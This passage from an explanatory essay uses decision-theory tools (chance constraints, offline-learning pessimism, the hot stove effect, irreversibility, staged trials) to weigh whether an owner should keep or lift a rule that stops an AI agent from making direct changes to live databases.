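A limit can also apply to the probability of making things worse. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, apply such a limit to a security assessment from the Vietnam War. The owner's colleague, whose prior has a mean of 1 in 10,000, expects removal to gain 0.01 per request but puts the probability that p is above break-even at 13.5%. A 10% limit on the probability of a loss would stop the colleague from removing the rule, but a 20% limit would not. The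 owner, who puts that probability at 82%, would keep the rule under either.

### Pessimism in learning from a fixed log

Machine-learning researchers call a similar principle *pessimism* in programs that learn from a log and cannot try anything new. For each action, the program estimates the average outcome q̂(a) and a margin b(a) for how wrong that estimate could be, then picks the action with the highest q̂(a) − b(a).

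Call the chosen action â and compare it with any other action a. If every margin is large enough to cover the error, then

q(â) ≥ q̂(â) − b(â) ≥ q̂(a) − b(a) ≥ q(a) − 2b(a).

The middle step holds because the program chose â. The program therefore does at most 2b(a) worse than it would with action a. A program that picks the highest estimate has no such guarantee, because it can choose a poor action whose value it badly overestimated. Jin, Yang and Wang (*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, 2021) proved a guarantee of this kind for series of decisions.

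For a live database, the agent's log shows an outcome of 0 for review, with no margin. A direct change could average anything from −4,999 to 1, so its estimate is −2,499 with a margin of 2,500. Under pessimism, the agent chooses review. The guarantee is that review will do at most 5,000 units worse than direct changes. This is useless because direct changes could be at most 1 unit better.

The program has to calculate the margin using only direct changes to live databases. If it also counted changes to test copies, the margin would be tiny and the program would choose a direct change.

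### How caution can preserve a bad rule

Pessimism suits a program that will never get more data. The rule's owner could get useful data, but not while the rule is always enforced. The log grows every year without lowering the cap on p, so the worst-case calculation keeps giving the same answer. If direct changes never fail, the rule wastes 20,000 units a year, and after ten years the total waste equals the loss from 40 outages. Ben-Michael and colleagues attribute their own method's bias toward the existing rule mainly to maximin, and warn that a lack of strong evidence for change does not mean the existing rule is a good one.

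Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a general form of this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They showed that people and organisations that repeat what has worked and drop what has failed become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. This happens because people who overrate an option keep using it and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it stop using it and so never learn that they were wrong.

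Suppose many companies let their agents change live databases directly, and each bans the practice if an outage occurs within the first 5,000 changes. If each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outage, direct changes are worthwhile, but 39% of the companies will ban them anyway, and their later logs will not show that the ban was a mistake. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, over 99% of the companies will correctly ban them. A survey of companies with such a rule would therefore include many that were just unlucky.

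Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because people give up less quickly after a failure. It also makes people persist longer with options that really are bad.

### When caution is justified

The objection is weaker when the harm could be irreversible. An owner who wrongly keeps a rule can remove it a year later and lose only that year's benefit, but one who wrongly removes a rule may be unable to undo the result. If a failed change could permanently destroy customers' only records, a loss of 10 million units, the break-even rate would be 1 in 10 million. Bringing the upper limit for p down to that rate would take 30 million clean changes, or 1,500 years of live requests. Keeping the rule would still lose at most 20,000 units a year.

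The people who wrote the rule may also have known something that is not in the log. Their decision is stronger evidence of danger if they were good at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Suppose that, before taking the rule's existence into account, the owner sees a 10% chance that p is 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 1 in 5,300, so expected value favours removal. If the company writes rules against 80% of dangerous actions and only 20% of harmless ones, the rule's existence raises the probability that p is 1 in 1,000 from 10% to 31%. The mean rises to about 1 in 2,650, which favours keeping the rule. If the company forbids harmless actions as often as dangerous ones, the rule's existence is not evidence of danger, and the owner should still remove it.

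The owner should therefore ask why the rule exists. An engineer may have found a fault that only affects live databases. Or the rule may date from a single outage caused by an older agent. In that case the rule is weak evidence about the current agent, and the owner shouldn't count the outage and the rule as two separate warnings.

A limited trial is an alternative to keeping the rule permanently or removing it entirely. For the owner whose mean is now 1 in 2,650, exempting 15,000 requests regardless of what happened would lose about 13,300 units on average. If the owner instead stops at the first outage, the same trial gains about 1,500 units on average, because it ends early when p is high and usually continues longer when p is low. If none of the 15,000 requests causes an outage and the owner then removes the rule, each later year adds about 1,500 units to the trial's expected value.

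Minimax regret with partial removal also leads to a trial. If p is capped at 1 in 1,000, the owner exempts 20% of live requests in the first year, or 4,000 changes. If none causes an outage, the 95% upper limit for p falls to about 1 in 1,300. If the owner uses this as the new cap, the exempt share rises to 27% in the second year. After a second year without an outage it rises to 62%, and after a third the owner removes the rule. If p were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no outage in the first year alone would be only 2%.

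Whether a trial is worth running depends on how much damage a single outage does. If each outage did 500,000 units of damage, the trial that stops at the first outage would lose about 417,000 units on average.
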